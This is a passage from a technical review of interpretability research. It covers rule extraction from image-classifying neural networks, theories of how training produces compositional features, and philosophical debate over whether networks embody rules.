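They attribute the failure in layer 3 to such inputs. Each is too weak to be included in a rule, but together they often change the result. M-of-N rules are also limited because they give all their conditions equal weight. For example, if a unit with on/off inputs is on when 2a + b + c exceeds 1.5, the short rule "a OR (b AND c)" is correct, but every M-of-N rule gets at least one of the eight possible input combinations wrong. So the failure in layer 3 doesn't prove that no short rules exist.

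Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their M-of-N search with CORELS, an algorithm that searches a wider class of rules. On the first layer of a small network that rates cars, CORELS reached 93.4% accuracy and the M-of-N search reached 90.3%, with rules of similar complexity. But CORELS ran out of memory on a network with a single layer of 25 hidden units, so it is unclear how much a wider search would help with images.

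The results for the output layer are much more encouraging. With a small penalty for complexity, the rules for MNIST agreed with the output units 98.7% of the time. Their average complexity of 0.06 is about that of a 4-of-8 rule, although each output unit has 128 inputs. A fair baseline is a rule that always answers "not a 7", which would be right for about 90% of digits. The extracted rules remove most of its errors. For the hidden layers, the paper reports errors of roughly 6% to 10% for some rules, but these are hard to judge without knowing how often each unit is on.

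It isn't clear why the autoencoder's output layer has no accurate rules. Perhaps features learned for reconstructing images don't separate the digits, so the output units have to combine many features.

Another experiment shows that fidelity depends on the test images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digits slightly so that the network misread all of them. When they replaced the output layer with their most complex rules, the new system read 376 of the altered digits correctly. This improved accuracy, but the rules and the network disagreed on at least those 376 digits. Rules that match a network on ordinary digits may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on unusual ones.

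All these results are also for one layer at a time, with the true activations of the previous layer as input. In a chain of rules, errors accumulate. If each condition were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three conditions in a rule would be right only 86% of the time. In his doctoral thesis, *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) gives this as one reason few researchers have attempted layer-by-layer extraction from deep networks.

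### Turning filters into named conditions

Many researchers avoid the problem by keeping most of the network and replacing only the end. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) did this in *ERIC* with VGG-16 networks trained to distinguish three kinds of road scene. They added up each filter's activations in the last convolutional layer and counted the filter as on if the total was above its average over the training images. A standard algorithm then built a decision tree that predicted the network's answer from these on/off values, and each path through the tree became a rule.

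The first rule for one network was "LW and not SG → street", where LW and SG are filters. The researchers named each filter by looking at the ten images that activated it most. LW responded to crowds and SG to grass, so the rule became "crowd and not grass → street". This would not work as a general definition of a street, but the network only had to distinguish streets from desert roads and forest roads.

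The best result was for these three classes, where 25 rules with 127 conditions were 90.3% accurate on test images, compared with 94.7% for the network. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the rules were only 69.6% accurate, compared with 90.9% for the network.

The rules sometimes reproduced the network's mistakes. Both classified a forest road as a street when the photograph showed people and no grass. Shared mistakes are better evidence that the two work alike than agreement on a typical street, but the paper shows only three such cases. One could count how often the two give the same wrong answer across the whole test set.

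Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, improved on this pipeline. They use a different cut-off and an algorithm that learns general rules with exceptions. They also name the filters automatically, by comparing them with outlined objects in photographs, much as network dissection does. An example is

bathroom ← bathtub and not bed and not exception 1,

where "exception 1" has a rule of its own. They tested the method on rooms and traffic signs, and compared it with published results for ERIC:

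| Classes | Network accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD conditions | ERIC fidelity | ERIC conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 93% | 28 | 89% | 52 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 85% | 49 | 82% | 118 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 67% | 131 | 65% | 171 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 46% | 131 | 39% | 208 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 418 | 73% | 626 |

Fidelity falls quickly as more classes of room are added. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more filters become important, so binarisation discards more information. The number of classes isn't the only factor, since 43 classes of traffic sign gave better results than five classes of room. Signs have clear, standard designs, while a living room can look a lot like a hotel room.

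The researchers also retrained the networks so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class. This reduced the rules for ten rooms from 131 conditions to 65, and those for traffic signs from 418 to 99, with no loss of fidelity. Retraining is sensible for someone who wants a readable classifier, but the rules then describe a modified network, so they are weaker evidence about what networks learn in ordinary training.

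Padalkar and colleagues suggest that people could write rules for new classes, such as "sand and water → beach". This would be a good test of the filters' names, because the rule would work only if the filters responded to sand and water.

### The easy end of the network

When NeSyFOLD classifies an image, it still runs all 13 of VGG-16's convolutional layers, which do most of the processing. The rules replace only the fully connected layers at the end. Even if the rules matched the original network's predictions perfectly, they would not explain how it detects a bathtub.

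The rules also don't capture how features are arranged, because both methods reduce a filter's whole feature map to one on/off value. A digit rule such as "loop and stem → 9" would also accept a 6. The rules can contain ANDs, ORs and NOTs, but they can't be compositional in the way a 9 is, with its loop above its stem.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, found that a few of the features entering a network's last layer are typically enough to reproduce its choice of class. For each photograph, they ranked these features by their contribution to the class the network had chosen, then added them one at a time until that class had the highest score. The median number needed was one in ResNet-50, trained on a thousand categories, and between three and seven in the other three networks they tested.

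This doesn't mean that one feature defines a category, because the ranking already uses the network's answer. Many features were often on but seldom needed. In another network, one feature was on for 93% of a class's images, but the procedure selected it for only 9%. This is a problem for any method, such as ExplaiNN, that infers a unit's role from how often it is on.

Geng and colleagues also blurred parts of each photograph until a selected feature fell below its cut-off. This is good evidence about which parts of the image the feature depends on, but not about how the earlier layers detect them.

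Townsend and colleagues tried chaining rules from the last convolutional layer back to the eighth. Accuracy dropped as they added layers, and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

### Rules that slide across an image

Binary neural networks avoid some of these losses because their units are already on or off. *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2020) trained such networks on black-and-white versions of digits, clothes and small colour photographs, then described each filter with a formula in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs.

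Each formula covers only a small patch and applies at every position, like the filter itself. The stroke filter from the first section could become

top left AND top middle AND top right AND NOT bottom left AND NOT bottom middle AND NOT bottom right,

where each condition means "ink at this pixel of the patch". In the small 7, it is true at two of the 15 positions, both along the top bar. Writing the rule separately for every position would take 90 conditions instead of 6. A max pooling layer then needs no search at all, because on binary inputs it is exactly an OR over positions.

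The algorithm starts with a random formula, repeatedly picks an example that the formula gets wrong, and adds or removes a condition to correct it. The researchers fixed the number of ANDs at 40 for their main comparison. They tested the chained formulas against a single formula that the same algorithm fitted directly to the network's inputs and answers. The chained formulas matched the network better on digits and clothes, and slightly better on photographs. Looking inside the network therefore improved the match, even though errors could accumulate along the chain.

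It is less clear how close the rules came to the network's accuracy. The paper describes the network as not significantly better than the rules on digits and clothes, but its table gives p-values of 0.00 for both comparisons, which means the network was significantly better.

The formulas are also hard to read. Those with few ANDs often depended on a single pixel. To get clearer pictures, Burkhardt and colleagues used 150 ANDs for a filter as large as the whole image and summed them into one picture. The results look like blurry digits and show roughly where ink helps satisfy the formula, but summing the ANDs hides which pixels must occur together.

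### Rules about patches

A condition about a patch should be easier to understand than one about a pixel. *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from such conditions. A small network was first trained to predict the digit from a 7 by 7 patch and its position, and it was right only 51% of the time. A second network received the predictions for all 484 patches together with the whole image, and the rules describe this second network.

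One rule for 0 requires patches at three particular places to look enough like parts of a 0, and one pixel to be nearly blank. It covers 3,362 training images. One rule for 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like parts of a 9, and a patch near the bottom not to look like part of an 8. The rule for 9 comes close to being compositional, because it combines several parts at fixed places and excludes a similar digit.

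The researchers applied the method to digits, to faces (happy or not) and to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories:

| | MNIST | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,825 | 7,277 | 22,233 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Training images covered per rule | 473 | 23 | 6 |
| Fidelity on test images | 99.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2.1% | 16.0% | 24.4% |

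The individual rules are short, but the rule sets are very large. For CIFAR-10, there is about one rule for every two of the 50,000 training images. Boutay and colleagues explain that a cat can appear in many positions, sizes and orientations, while digits and faces are usually centred. Their method also requires every rule to match the network perfectly on the training images, which favours narrow rules.

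The fidelity figures are inflated because an image that no rule covers counts as agreement. Excluding these images lowers fidelity on CIFAR-10 from 76.6% to about 69%. On MNIST, fidelity stays at 99%, but high accuracy already guarantees most of that agreement. The network is 99.6% accurate and the rule set 98.8%, so they must agree on at least 98.4% of the images.

The rules also leave a lot unexplained. A condition such as "this patch looks like part of a 9" is the output of a neural network from which nobody has extracted rules. On average, a digit satisfies about 14 rules that agree with the network. Each may be a reliable sign of the answer, but it is unclear which conditions, if any, the network depends on. To test this, one could alter only the patches named in one rule and check whether the answer changes.

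### Precise rules that miss many digits

Feature-guided analysis looks for one reliable rule for each feature and doesn't try to reproduce every answer the network gives. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, replicated the method on MNIST. For each digit, they built a decision tree from unit activations and kept the path that covered the most training images without error.

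Precision is the share that show the digit among images that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of images of the digit that satisfy the rule. In the first network, precision averaged 99.6%, but recall was only 60.3%. The average rule had 23 conditions.

| Recall on test images | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for 7 | 52.9% | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| Rule for "line" (1, 4 or 7) | 28.7% | 59.3% | 89.8% |
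| Rule for "circle" (0, 6, 8 or 9) | 30.2% | 39.1% | 50.3% |
| Average of all rules | 60.3% | 76.4% | 82.3% |

Each rule is a single AND, so low recall suggests that a full description would need an OR of several rules. It would be useful to check whether the 7s that the first network's rule misses are mostly crossed. But differences in handwriting can't fully explain the low recall, since for the second network a single rule covers nearly all the 7s. That network's hidden layers have only ten and five units, which may force it to represent all 7s in a similar way.

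The "circle" results are some evidence against a shared loop detector in the layers tested. If one unit responded to every loop, a short rule with high recall should exist. However, high recall for a group of digits is weak evidence that they share a visible part. When Formica and colleagues tried all 375 groups of two to four digits in a retrained version of the third network, the groups with the best rules included 0 with 5 and 1 with 2, as well as more obvious pairs such as 4 with 9.

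Some of the precise rules are also less informative than they seem, because they come close to restating the network's answer. In the first network, the rules for six of the ten digits start with the digit's own output score. The rule for 1, for instance, requires the network's score for 1 to exceed 5.34.

The rules also depend on the training images. When the researchers retrained the third network on different subsets of the digits, average recall varied between 75% and 85%.

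### A decision tree that never disagrees

A decision tree can reproduce any network of ReLU units with perfect fidelity. Each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is simple arithmetic. The tree can therefore test the units one by one and end each branch with a formula for the output.

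For the unit max(0, a + b − 1), which defeated every on/off rule in the first section, the tree needs only one question:

- Is a + b greater than 1?
  - If yes, the output is a + b − 1.
  - If no, the output is 0.

This is correct for both bold loops and faint strokes because the question uses the exact values of a and b. But it is just the unit written another way. Unlike "loop AND stroke", it doesn't separate the loop from the stroke.

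*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. This holds even for networks with random weights, so the existence of such a tree, like that of a DNF formula, is not evidence that a network has learned rules.

The trees can also be huge. A layer of 64 units has up to 2⁶⁴ on/off patterns, about 18 quintillion, although many may never occur. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes an exact conversion whose trees grow exponentially with network size. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues developed a faster method that also handles convolutional networks, but they warn that image tasks may still be too large for it.

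They also accept that people may not be able to understand the trees, because each question can involve many inputs at once. They use the trees to calculate exactly how much each input contributes to an answer. These contributions are useful for checking other explanation methods, several of which gave different results, but they aren't a set of rules.

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, obtain simpler trees by tracing how the network processes one input at a time. They keep only the contributions that are "sufficiently relevant" to each unit's activation, and combine the resulting paths into one tree. Whether this tree is equivalent to the network depends on the cut-off. For example, a unit that receives ten contributions of 0.1 and one of −0.9 has a total of 0.1, so it is on. If the cut-off removes everything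 smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, only the −0.9 is left and the unit appears to be off. This error would be especially likely in layers where many weak inputs matter together, such as the third layer of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's digit networks.

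## Why training can produce combinations and shared alternatives

Extracted rules describe a network after training, but they don't explain why training would produce units that combine parts or merge alternatives when nobody programs the network to do either. To study this, researchers design tasks whose correct structure they know, train networks on them, and work out mathematically what the training should do.

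### Digits built from interchangeable parts

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a recipe for generating such tasks. Each class is a combination of features, and each feature is a combination of smaller features. Every class and feature also has several interchangeable versions. Here is a tiny instance with two classes, 9 and 8, and three kinds of stroke, a, b and c:

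| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | loop above stem | loop above hook |
| 8 | loop above loop | hook above hook |
| Loop | ab | bc |
| Stem | aa | cb |
| Hook | ba | cc |

(The hooks stand for the curled tail of a 9, or for the loops of an 8 that a careless writer left open.)

To generate a 9, we pick one of its versions, such as loop above stem, and then a version of each part, such as ab for the loop and cb for the stem. The resulting "image" is abcb. Replacing ab with bc gives bccb, which is also a 9.

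Five numbers define a task:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| n_c | classes | 2 |
| L | levels of rules | 2 |
| s | parts in each combination | 2 |
| m | versions of each class or feature | 2 |
| v | features available at each level | 3 |

A computer then picks the rules at random, on the condition that no combination belongs to two different features.

Every class and feature is therefore an OR of ANDs. For example, a loop is "a then b" OR "b then c". No single stroke is enough to identify a loop, because stroke a can also begin a stem and stroke b can also begin a hook.

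One of the paper's tasks has three levels, two parts per combination, and 8 classes, versions and features. It contains 8⁸ images, about 16.8 million, but only 192 rules generate them all. A flat list with one rule per image would be about 87,000 times as long. For a deep network, the number of training images needed is roughly

P* ≈ n_c × m^L,

which is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 for this task, or about 0.02% of the images. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed the formula with convolutional networks on tasks of various sizes. They counted a task as learned when the error on new images fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. Fully connected networks with only two layers did much worse, and needed a substantial fraction of all possible images.

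### Why interchangeable versions merge

The formula comes from a simple observation about counts. These are the pairs that can appear in the upper half of an image in the tiny task:

| Upper half | Images of a 9 | Images of an 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ab (loop) | 4 | 2 |
| bc (loop) | 4 | 2 |
| ba (hook) | 0 | 2 |
| cc (hook) | 0 | 2 |

The two versions of a loop have identical counts, and so do the two versions of a hook. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The adjustment for each pair depends on how often the pair occurs with each label, so ab and bc get the same adjustments and end up with the same effect. This produces an OR without any label for "loop".

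With few training images, the counts are noisy. With P images, each pair appears at a given position in about P/(n_c × m × v) images of each class, and the relative noise is one over the square root of this number. The real differences between features are about one over the square root of m^L/(m × v) in relative size. The noise is as large as these differences when P = n_c × m^L, the same number as before.

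The argument only works if each part alone gives some evidence of the class. Suppose a 9 were a loop above a stem or a stem above a loop, and an 8 were two loops or two stems. Loops and stems would then be equally common in each half of both digits, so neither half alone would help identify the digit. Cagnetta and colleagues built larger tasks with this property, and deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible images. So gradient descent doesn't find every AND, even in a network with the right architecture, because it first needs partial evidence from the parts.

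### Invariance, layer by layer

To see whether trained networks really merge versions, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every combination at one level with another version of the same feature. For each layer, they then calculated

sensitivity = average squared change in activations after the swap ÷ average squared difference between two random images.

A sensitivity of 0 means the swap has no effect on the layer, and a value near 1 means it has about as much effect as switching to an unrelated image.

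In networks trained on enough images, layers from the second onwards were insensitive to swaps among the lowest-level versions, such as ab for bc. Layers from the third onwards were also insensitive to swaps one level up, and so on. Sensitivity to swaps at every level fell at about the same training set size, close to n_c × m^L, which is also where the error fell.

This is good evidence of disjunctive structure. Because ab and bc have no stroke in common at the same position, a layer can't treat them alike just by detecting something they share. It also has to distinguish ab from aa, so it must take account of both strokes. But the measurement covers whole layers and does not show which units merge them.

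In a digit network, one could erase the crossbar from crossed 7s and measure each layer's sensitivity to the change. The theory predicts low sensitivity in the later layers if the training set is large enough. But plain and crossed 7s share a top bar and a stem, so low sensitivity could also mean that the network does not use the crossbar. Two versions of a digit with less in common, such as an open and a closed 4, would be a better test.

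Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to the photographs in CIFAR-10. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 versions of each feature, it gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training images, comparable to the number modern networks need. But nobody knows how many levels or versions a photograph has, and with four levels and 15 versions the formula would give about 500,000, ten times the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

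### Blank space, rare versions and a proof

In the original model, every position contains a stroke and every part has a fixed place. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) added blank positions, so that each part can shift a little without changing the class. With s₀ blanks for each part, a convolutional network needs about (s₀ + 1)² times as many images. Without shared weights, the factor is (s₀ + 1)^L, where L is the number of levels. For one blank and five levels, these factors are 4 and 32.

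The networks became insensitive to shifts and to swapped versions at the same training set size. Tomasini and Wyart use this to explain why networks trained on CIFAR-10 that react less to slight distortions of an image also make fewer errors. The match is encouraging, but the shifts in their model are much simpler than the slants, curves and varying pen widths of handwriting.

The original model also makes all versions equally common. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses an extension with unequal frequencies. With unequal frequencies, a network trained on digits might merge common versions early and need many more images to merge rare ones. Cagnetta and colleagues expected something like this when they suggested the extension.

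*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the model as especially tractable because its structure is regular and its rules are unambiguous. Handwriting is irregular and ambiguous. For example, the same mark can be a carelessly written 1 or 7.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn these tasks from roughly m^L images. The proof assumes a network that is trained one layer at a time and groups its inputs to match the task, so it doesn't cover ordinary training. The paper also notes that the labels alone generally don't determine the exact rules. Each layer instead learns a stand-in that the next layer can use. A network could therefore solve a rule-based task perfectly without containing the rules that generated it.

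### Many ANDs in the same units

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) examines how a layer can compute many ANDs when they share its units. In the paper's theory, feature channel coding, each AND has a code, a set of units that all receive positive weights from the same inputs. Every unit in the code computes the AND, and the next layer adds up the results.

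Suppose a network should output yes for "loop AND stem" (a 9) or "bar AND slant" (a 7). Units 1, 2 and 3 each have a weight of 1 from both loop and stem, and units 3, 4 and 5 each have a weight of 1 from both bar and slant. All other weights are 0, every bias is −1, and each unit applies a ReLU.

| Parts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
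| Loop and stem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bar and slant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Loop and bar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2, the output unit gives the right answer in every row. Unit 3 belongs to both codes and is on whenever any two of the four parts are present. Studied alone, it looks like a 2-of-4 rule that accepts a loop with a bar, because the ANDs are visible only when the units are studied together.

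Adler and colleagues found similar codes in trained networks. One network had 16 on/off inputs, 16 hidden units and one output, and learned an OR of eight ANDs, each joining two inputs. Hidden units with a positive weight to the output had almost identical weights for the two inputs of each AND, and their biases were clearly negative. Hidden units with a negative weight to the output mostly gave the two inputs weights of opposite sign. These units responded when one input was on without the other, lowering the output.

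There were enough hidden units for every AND to have its own, but the codes overlapped anyway. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are far more overlapping solutions than non-overlapping ones, so gradient descent is more likely to reach an overlapping one. If so, polysemantic units don't necessarily mean that a network has too few units.

The researchers could also recover the formula from the weights by ignoring their signs and pairing each input with the one whose weights to the hidden units were most similar. When the network had enough training data to learn the task well, this almost always identified all the pairs. The method worked this well partly because every input belonged to exactly one AND.

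### Limits of the codes

For ANDs of four inputs, the researchers increased the number of ANDs until training failed. Errors began to accumulate when there were about as many ANDs as hidden units. They explain this by counting the positive weights available. With j hidden units, ℓ inputs and k ANDs, about half the units count towards a yes, and about half of their weights are positive. Each AND needs four positive weights in a unit, so the average number of coding units per AND is about

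(j × ℓ ÷ 4) ÷ (4 × k) = jℓ / 16k.

With 32 of each, the result is 2. Errors began when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2, and the networks didn't solve the task another way. This account of these networks is convincing, but the patterns also depended on how the researchers chose the training examples.

Networks trained on a plain OR had almost no bias in the hidden units that counted towards a yes, with an average of 0.008 compared with −0.61 for the ANDs. The size of the bias is essential for telling an AND from an OR, because the two can have the same signs, as in the first section's table.

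A network trained on an AND of ORs learned an equivalent formula instead. In digit terms, "(loop OR hook) AND (stem OR bar)" became

NOT ((no loop AND no hook) OR (no stem AND no bar)).

The two formulas give the same answers, so we can't tell from the rule behind the labels which ANDs and ORs to expect inside the network.

In the experiment closest to vision, the network had to detect four consecutive inked pixels in a row of 128. It was 99% accurate on new rows. On average, about 13 hidden units coded for each possible position, and all of these units had a negative bias. Using only these codes, Adler and colleagues could correctly locate every run of four in 83% of rows, even though the network had been trained only on whether a row contained one.

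All the networks in these experiments were small and fully connected rather than convolutional, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A convolutional network wouldn't need separate codes for each position in the pixel task, because one filter with four weights of 1 and a bias of −3, followed by max pooling, would solve it. Deeper networks are also harder to interpret because the inputs to later layers are mixtures of features. Adler and colleagues propose untangling the layers one by one, but they have no general method beyond the first layer.

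For a digit network, the theory predicts groups of units that all have negative biases and positive weights from both a loop filter in the upper half and a stem filter in the lower half. Finding such groups would support the theory but not prove it, because neighbouring positions in a feature map are often active together, so training may give them similar weights even if no unit requires both to be active.

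### Adding up familiar parts

Combinations missing from the training set are a harder test. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyse how kernel models handle them. A kernel model computes its output for a new input by adding up the influence of the training examples, weighted by their similarity to that input. Very wide neural networks, or networks with large initial weights, behave much like kernel models because their hidden units hardly change during training.

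Suppose the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that, for inputs with two components, the output must then have this form:

- For a pair in the training set: value of the first component + value of the second + value of the pair.
- For a new pair: value of the first component + value of the second.

When inputs have three or more components, the model also assigns a new input a value for each smaller combination of its components that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. The model can memorise any AND it sees in training, but it can't use the value of one pair to infer the value of another.

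A model that adds one value for the top part and one for the bottom part, then applies a threshold, can compute AND or OR and extend them to new pairs. It can't compute "exactly one loop". The sums for "loop above stem" and "stem above loop" have the same total as the sums for "loop above loop" and "stem above stem", because both totals contain the same four values. So the two images with one loop can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it.

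Even when addition is the right answer, the model can get it partly wrong. Suppose each component has a hidden number and the model must output their sum. Gradient descent favours solutions that spread the weight around, so some of each training answer goes to the value of the pair. A new pair has no such value, and the output is too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. When the hidden numbers are balanced around zero, the output for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

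slope = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is how many of the hidden numbers appeared in training with every possible partner, and S measures how strongly the model represents each single component. S is 0.5 if the model doesn't represent pairs at all.

| | S = 0.3 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1 |
| p = 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| p = 4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |

With p = 1 and S = 0.4, the model outputs 4 for a new pair whose numbers add up to 6. Representing the pair allows a model to learn an AND, but here it makes the model worse at handling new pairs.

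### Tests with pairs of handwritten digits

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested this on convolutional networks. Each input showed two MNIST digits. Each kind of digit was randomly assigned a number between −4 and 4, and the correct output was the sum of the two numbers. As predicted, the outputs for new pairs were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small. The slope was closer to 1 when the training set included more pairs or when the digits were further apart. Digits that are close together fall within the same filters, so the network represents them more as a pair.

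In a second task, one digit indicated which of two other digits determined the answer. When the researchers left a large block of combinations out of the training set, the networks did worse than chance on them because they had learned a shortcut. The first digit alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training images, but this prediction was always wrong for the omitted combinations. With smaller gaps in the training set, the networks did better than chance.

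The theory predicts the direction of these effects well, but not their size. The networks weren't kernel models, because their internal representations changed considerably during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld also averaged the outputs over many images of each pair before testing them for additivity, which hides any variation due to handwriting. The assumption about similarity is also unrealistic for digits, since a 1 looks more like a 7 than like an 8. The experiment reduces this problem by assigning the numbers randomly, but ordinary digit networks are trained without that step.

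Two other papers help show how widely the theory applies. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports that networks trained on rotated MNIST digits handled new combinations by superimposing activation patterns memorised from related images. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) finds that a kernel theory accurately describes the fine-tuning of pretrained models, but notes that other learning biases matter in other settings, including some fine-tuning. The kernel finding fits Fischer and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning VGG-S on flowers mostly rerouted existing information.

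### When hidden units change

A network whose hidden units change substantially during training can sometimes go beyond addition. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks to judge whether two items belonged to the same hidden group. If A matches B and B matches C, the network should conclude that A matches C, even if it has never encountered that pair. Kernel models can't do this. Fully connected ReLU networks with small initial weights could, because each hidden unit gave the same weights to all the items in a group. Such a unit can compute

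(A OR B OR C in first place) AND (A OR B OR C in second place),

which covers the missing pair automatically. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST digits failed at this task when the two digits were in the same place, but improved as the digits moved apart.

Cagnetta and colleagues found a similar difference in the Random Hierarchy Model. Deep networks whose hidden units barely changed during training could not learn the tasks efficiently, even when their architecture matched the rules. Merging alternatives seems to require training that changes the hidden units, while a fixed representation with enough detail can memorise individual combinations.

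An experiment with digits could show which of these an ordinary network does. The training set would include 7s with both straight and curled stems, but only 9s with straight stems. If the network adds up familiar parts, training will have made a curled stem count only towards other digits, so a curled 9 should score noticeably lower than a straight one. If the network has instead learned from the 7s to treat the two stems as interchangeable, the scores should be about the same.

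## What it would mean for a network to be a rule system

A network that scored the curled 9 as high as the straight one would behave as if it followed the rule "a loop above any kind of stem is a 9". A stronger claim is that something inside the network corresponds to this rule, and a still stronger one is that the network looks the rule up. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes these as conforming to a rule, knowing it tacitly and knowing it explicitly.

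### Three machines that read digits

Suppose there are 12 ways to write a loop and 15 ways to write a stem, and every digit has one of these shapes in each half. Four rules then cover all 729 possible images:

| Upper half | Lower half | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Stem | 9 |
| Stem | Loop | 6 |
| Loop | Loop | 8 |
| Stem | Stem | 1 |

An "album" machine has a separate unit for each of the 729 images, each connected directly to the right answer. A "parts" machine has one detector for any kind of loop in the upper half, and similar detectors for upper stems, lower loops and lower stems. Each of its answer units combines two of these detectors. A "rulebook" machine has the same four detectors, but it also stores a copy of the table and has a procedure that reads it line by line until a line matches the image.

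All three conform to the rules, since they give the right answer for every image. The parts machine also embodies them, because it uses the same unit for every answer that depends on an upper loop. Disabling that unit makes the machine fail on all 324 images with a loop at the top, whereas disabling a unit in the album affects only one image. The rulebook machine embodies the rules too, and it is the only one that consults them. If we change the 9 in its table to a 4, it will label all 180 nines as 4s, even though its detectors and procedure haven't changed.

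An ordinary convolutional network doesn't consult rules in this sense, because its weights determine what happens to an image and no other part of the network reads them as instructions. But this doesn't settle whether it is a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a conventional computer needn't store its rules either, because engineers can build its whole program into the wiring. It must, however, explicitly represent the symbols it works on, such as "upper half: loop". The open question for a digit network is therefore whether it embodies rules or only conforms to them.

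### Why behaviour leaves the rules open

Budding gives the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. If ear shape and pupil shape always go together in the photographs, the network's behaviour fits the rules "pointy ears → cat" and "floppy ears → dog" just as well as "slit pupils → cat" and "round pupils → dog". Testing the network on a picture of an animal with floppy ears and slit pupils would rule out one set, but many other sets of rules would still fit. No image can distinguish the album, parts and rulebook machines, because they give the same output for all 729 images.

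The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised this problem for grammar in 1970. If several sets of rules describe what people say, and speakers can't state any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the right one. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer by the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. A speaker might have learned the 20 words and how to combine them, or 100 separate sentences. To find out, we can teach the speaker one sentence with a new name. Only someone who learned the words will then understand the new name with the other nine predicates.

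For digits, we could train a network to accept a cross above a stem as another way to write a 9, then show it a cross above a loop. The network should answer 8 if it has learned to treat the cross as an upper loop, but probably won't if it has only linked the cross to the answer 9. This is stricter than the test with curled stems, because a curled stem looks somewhat like a straight one, and a network could pass that test through resemblance alone.

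Success would be good evidence against the view that the network only matches images to stored examples. It wouldn't show which units are responsible for the behaviour, and it couldn't distinguish a network that detects and combines parts from one that applies rules.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn, writing when networks were becoming popular as models of the mind, argued that some abilities come together. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbol system explains this easily, since it builds both sentences from the same parts in the same way. In a network without such structure, understanding each sentence could be a separate ability, and having one would not guarantee having the other. If a network did guarantee it, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network merely implements a symbol system, as electronic circuits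 implement a program. On their argument, neither kind of network would provide a new theory of thought.

The corresponding abilities for digits are recognising a loop above a stem (a 9) and a stem above a loop (a 6). Convolution partly links them, because a filter has the same weights at every position and so detects a loop equally well in either half of the image. But the layers near the output usually don't share weights across positions, so they can learn to associate an upper loop with a 9 without learning anything about lower loops. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a network that recognises 9s will also recognise 6s.

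Russin and colleagues describe two objections to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that it proves too much, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system, and such a network also has the basic features that supposedly prevent networks from having the right structure. Robert Hadley noted in 1997 that symbol systems don't guarantee related abilities either, since someone could program one to understand only one of two related sentences. Russin and colleagues also argue that recent networks have plausibly acquired the abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would lack.

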